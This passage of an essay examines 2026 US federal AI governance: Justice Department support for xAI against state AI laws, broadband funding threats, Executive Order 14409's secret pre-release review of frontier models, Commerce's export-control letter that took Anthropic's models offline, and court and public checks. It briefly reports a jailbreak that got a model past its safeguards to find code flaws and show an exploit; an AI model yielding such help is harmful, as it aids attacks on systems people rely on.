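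The rewrite also left the administration without a precedent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that supports state AI laws, thought the rewrite might make some or all of xAI's claims moot (EPIC). No court is known to have ruled on whether the original act was constitutional, so other states have no judgment from which to learn what to avoid.

### Other states

In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). In both cases xAI had sued first, and the department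 is not known to have sued a state itself over an AI law.

No state is known to have lost broadband money because of its AI laws either. The money comes from a $42 billion program Congress created in 2021 to connect homes and businesses without good internet service. About $21 billion was left after the first round of plans, and the order targeted the part of it that could be spent on things other than building networks. In June 2026, Arielle Roth, who runs the program at Commerce, told a House subcommittee that she had made "no final decision" on tying it to state AI laws. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Her point resembles the reasoning in the sanctuary city case, and the administration would have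 a hard time answering it in court.

The delay affected states with and without AI laws. Three Republican senators, from Nebraska, Kansas and Maine, wrote to Commerce in March asking for another round of broadband construction. In September, Commerce agreed to spend some of the leftover money that way. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions no condition about AI laws in the new round, and says Commerce left other uses to later guidance. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that this guidance would not come right away. California, which has some of the country's strictest AI laws, accepted its main broadband grant that autumn. It disputed some of the federal conditions, but *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) describes a disagreement over net neutrality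 and telephone service.

The threat of losing money may still have discouraged some legislators, though this would be hard to measure. Axios also reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. This informal pressure needs no legal authority and may have stopped more legislation than the task force has. Still, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and by June 2026 states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

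### Back to Congress

Order 14365 also required Trump's advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The White House released the recommendation on March 20, 2026. Axios described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Under the order, the recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or how states buy and use AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so the task force can still challenge state laws on those subjects.

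By asking Congress for a single national standard, the White House conceded that it could not get one by executive order. The December order had already suggested this by describing its measures as something to do "until such a national standard exists." Its defenders could say it was always meant to pressure Congress, and that lawsuits and funding threats give states and companies a reason to want a federal settlement. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, which appeared less than three months after the recommendation, offers some support for this view. But the draft combined preemption with new safety duties for large developers, so even its Republican sponsor was offering something in return.

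In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general called on Congress to create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The same month, Trump's Attorney General, Todd Blanche, opposed new AI laws and said existing ones were enough (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). In November, the Justice Department set up a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

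## Is it democratically legitimate to govern AI by executive order?

A president can act lawfully and still have little democratic legitimacy. That legitimacy depends on whether the people affected by a decision had some say in it, through officials they elected, and can hold someone responsible for the result. The Trump administration's dealings with frontier AI developers in 2026 are a good test because they went from a voluntary program to a worldwide shutdown of two models in ten days, without any vote in Congress.

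### From a voluntary preview to a shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. Some officials, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted the government to see such models before the public did. The White House drafted an order and invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the leaders were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system.

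Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days of access, cut from 90, before any other outsider gets it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners," who also get early access. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order defines neither who can be a trusted partner nor how long this early access lasts, so a model could stay limited to the government and trusted partners indefinitely. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

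On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over the secrecy of these programs.

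The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the jailbreak had led the model to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

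While the controls were still in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected to making such vetting the long-term norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It got approval for a broad launch in early July. By August 3, the White House had finished the framework for voluntary reviews but would not publish it. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and one senator's objection blocked the AI Safety Board bill the same day.

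Critics on both left and right doubt that any of this was voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result as involuntary preapproval. This seems right for June, when a refusal would have looked very risky. It is harder to judge for later models because so little is public about how the government reviews them.

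### Is using a model an export?

In the June letter, Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it rather than Order 14409, so the administration could say that Congress had voted for the power it used. There is still legal doubt about whether Congress gave it that much power.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security has noted that Commerce had sent such letters before, but never one this broad. Earlier letters typically concerned specific customers who might be involved in programs such as weapons of mass destruction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that one regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

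A more basic problem is that giving foreigners access to Fable 5 may not be an "export." Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad probably would be. Under the regulations, a company also makes a "deemed export" if it releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

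Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can eventually give away some of what makes it valuable. In a practice called distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the compiled version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as a deemed export.

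The administration had also weakened its own position in May 2025, when Trump's Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian software developers in Canada, sued over the letter on June 23. It said the harm from losing Fable 5 was "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and asked the court to cancel the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and may have made the case moot. No court is known to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could still send a similar letter to another developer.

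### The case for presidential action

Speed is the easiest advantage of executive orders to defend. If a new model can help people break into hospitals or power companies, a government that first needs months of notice and comment will act too late. This justifies acting before Congress does, but not leaving Congress out for good. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law could preserve most of the speed of an executive order.

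The executive branch also has information that the public lacks. The NSA may know about weaknesses in American systems that a model could exploit, and publishing its test results could help attackers. These are good reasons for the executive to run the tests, but weaker reasons for it to write all the rules, since congressional committees routinely handle classified information.

Another argument is that the president is elected too. Elena Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, made the best-known version of it in *Presidential Administration* (2001), arguing that presidents who openly direct federal agencies make them more effective and more accountable. Most voters could not name the official who signs an export control letter, but they know who the president is. A president also answers to the whole country, while a committee chair answers to one state or district.

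Kagan's argument supports a published order much better than a confidential letter, because voters cannot judge a president on decisions they do not know about. She was also writing mainly about powers that Congress had already given to agencies. Trump cannot run again, though voters can still punish his party. Republicans lost both chambers in November, but an election fought on many issues is weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

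### Rules that change with a phone call

Executive orders are easy to reverse, which can help voters change policy through elections, although critics usually treat this fragility as a defect. Trump kept a campaign promise when he revoked Biden's Order 14110. If Biden's policy had been a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it, so it might well have outlasted the election. Easy reversal is also useful in a field where a sensible rule can be out of date within a year.

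This defense works only when an election comes between a policy and its reversal. No election separated the White House's invitation to the May ceremony, Sacks's telephone call, and the signing 12 days after the call. Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted Trump to sign the order, though they accepted that it could delay releases and let officials pick winners. They concluded from the episode that stability on AI "will have to come from Congress," at least while a phone call can change the administration's policy.

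Lobbyists call senators too, and it is ordinary politics for a president to listen to rival supporters and change his mind. Days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. But a lobbyist has to persuade far more people to change a law than to change an executive order. One senator can sometimes block a bill, as happened on September 29, but cannot rewrite a law that has already passed.

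Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that, without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. The June letter came 17 days after their article. Trump had signed the order by then, but agencies were still writing the framework, and the order did not prevent the improvisation. The sudden changes left some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation," according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Whatever its legal problems, Biden's reporting rule had a published text that companies could comment on.

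Some of what a president does with AI is hard to undo. A later president can tighten the rules on releasing models, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once people around the world have downloaded them.

### A framework nobody can read

Legislation leaves a public record of votes, drafts and hearings, but the record for Order 14409 is very thin. Protect Democracy requested the text of the AI evaluation framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In mid-September, the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On October 30, the government refused to release anything more, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement.

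Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the withheld records, which total 60 pages, from the government's index. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a May 24 draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record covering the program's legal authority. The other 28 are communications to AI companies, mostly emails, identifying which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The public therefore cannot read the rules, the legal reasoning behind them or the list of who benefits.

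The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet a White House official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified in August. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn what the government fears most. But Protect Democracy asked for the procedure, the participants and the legal basis, not the tests or thresholds. Congress has combined a public statute with secret individual orders for foreign intelligence surveillance, and something similar seems possible here. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know as of October which models the framework covered or whether companies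 could share those models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

Congress has some leverage over one part of the program. Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, where companies and the government share information about software flaws. Protect Democracy's complaint notes that this sharing depends on liability protections in a 2015 law, which Congress has to keep renewing. An administration official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged." Members could demand to see the framework before voting for renewal, but letting the protections lapse would make it harder to fix the flaws.

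### Favored companies and disfavored ones

The Just Security essay describes the order as part of a "chokepoint state," in which officials govern by controlling access to something valuable, in this case early access to the best models, and use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. The order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Large developers can therefore help write rules that entrench them, and may prefer this to a statute. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

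Some favoritism is hard to avoid. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, it makes sense to let the companies that maintain the software fix them first, and many of those companies are large. Without government involvement, the developer alone would choose who got early access. But this is a reason to publish the criteria for choosing who gets it. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would have no reliable way to find out if it did.

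The opposite worry is that the administration will treat companies it dislikes more harshly. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude when Commerce sent its letter. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the institute's Adam Thierer said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic." The jailbreak offers a less sinister explanation, and the administration's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was not concerned only with Anthropic. Still, Anthropic received an order with a 90-minute deadline rather than a request. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether the models' risks justified that difference.

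### What courts can check

Courts can correct a president who favors friends or exceeds a statute, but someone has to sue and the case has to last long enough for a ruling. A company that accepts the government's terms usually no longer has a reason to sue. Companies left out of the trusted partner program might struggle to prove that the government, not the developer, excluded them.

In the Pentagon dispute, a developer did fight the government, and it won in one court and lost in another. In February and March 2026, the administration labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in late August and called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). On September 25, a divided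 panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

Judges therefore examine these decisions, and at least one was willing to reject a national security claim. But the first of these rulings took about six months. Developers now release major models every few weeks, so a government that lost in court could still have kept a model off the market for most of its useful life.

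### Whether the public minds

Public disapproval might restrain a president when Congress and the courts do not. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), political scientists Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski tested for such disapproval with three nationally representative survey experiments on different policies. People judged both the president and the policy more harshly when the president had acted alone than when the policy came about through legislation. This effect was largest among people who supported the policy. In a separate study of actions by presidents from Lincoln to Obama, people who disliked unilateral power in general also tended to think less of what presidents had done with it.

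Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner also used survey experiments in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), but their result was less reassuring. They found that Americans do not instinctively reject unilateral action as a threat to checks and balances, and mostly judge it by whether they like the policy and belong to the president's party. On this view, the public restrains a president only when politicians and other critics persuade people that the action is objectionable.

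These findings are partly compatible. People may prefer legislation when all else is equal, as Reeves and Rogowski found, but care more about party and policy when those differ. Neither study covered AI, where many people have no settled view and might not notice how a policy was made. Secrecy would weaken the check that Christenson and Kriner describe, since critics cannot rally people against terms they have not seen. Partisan signals on AI are also unusually mixed. In May, Bannon wanted Trump to make testing mandatory, while Sacks persuaded him to put off even a voluntary version.
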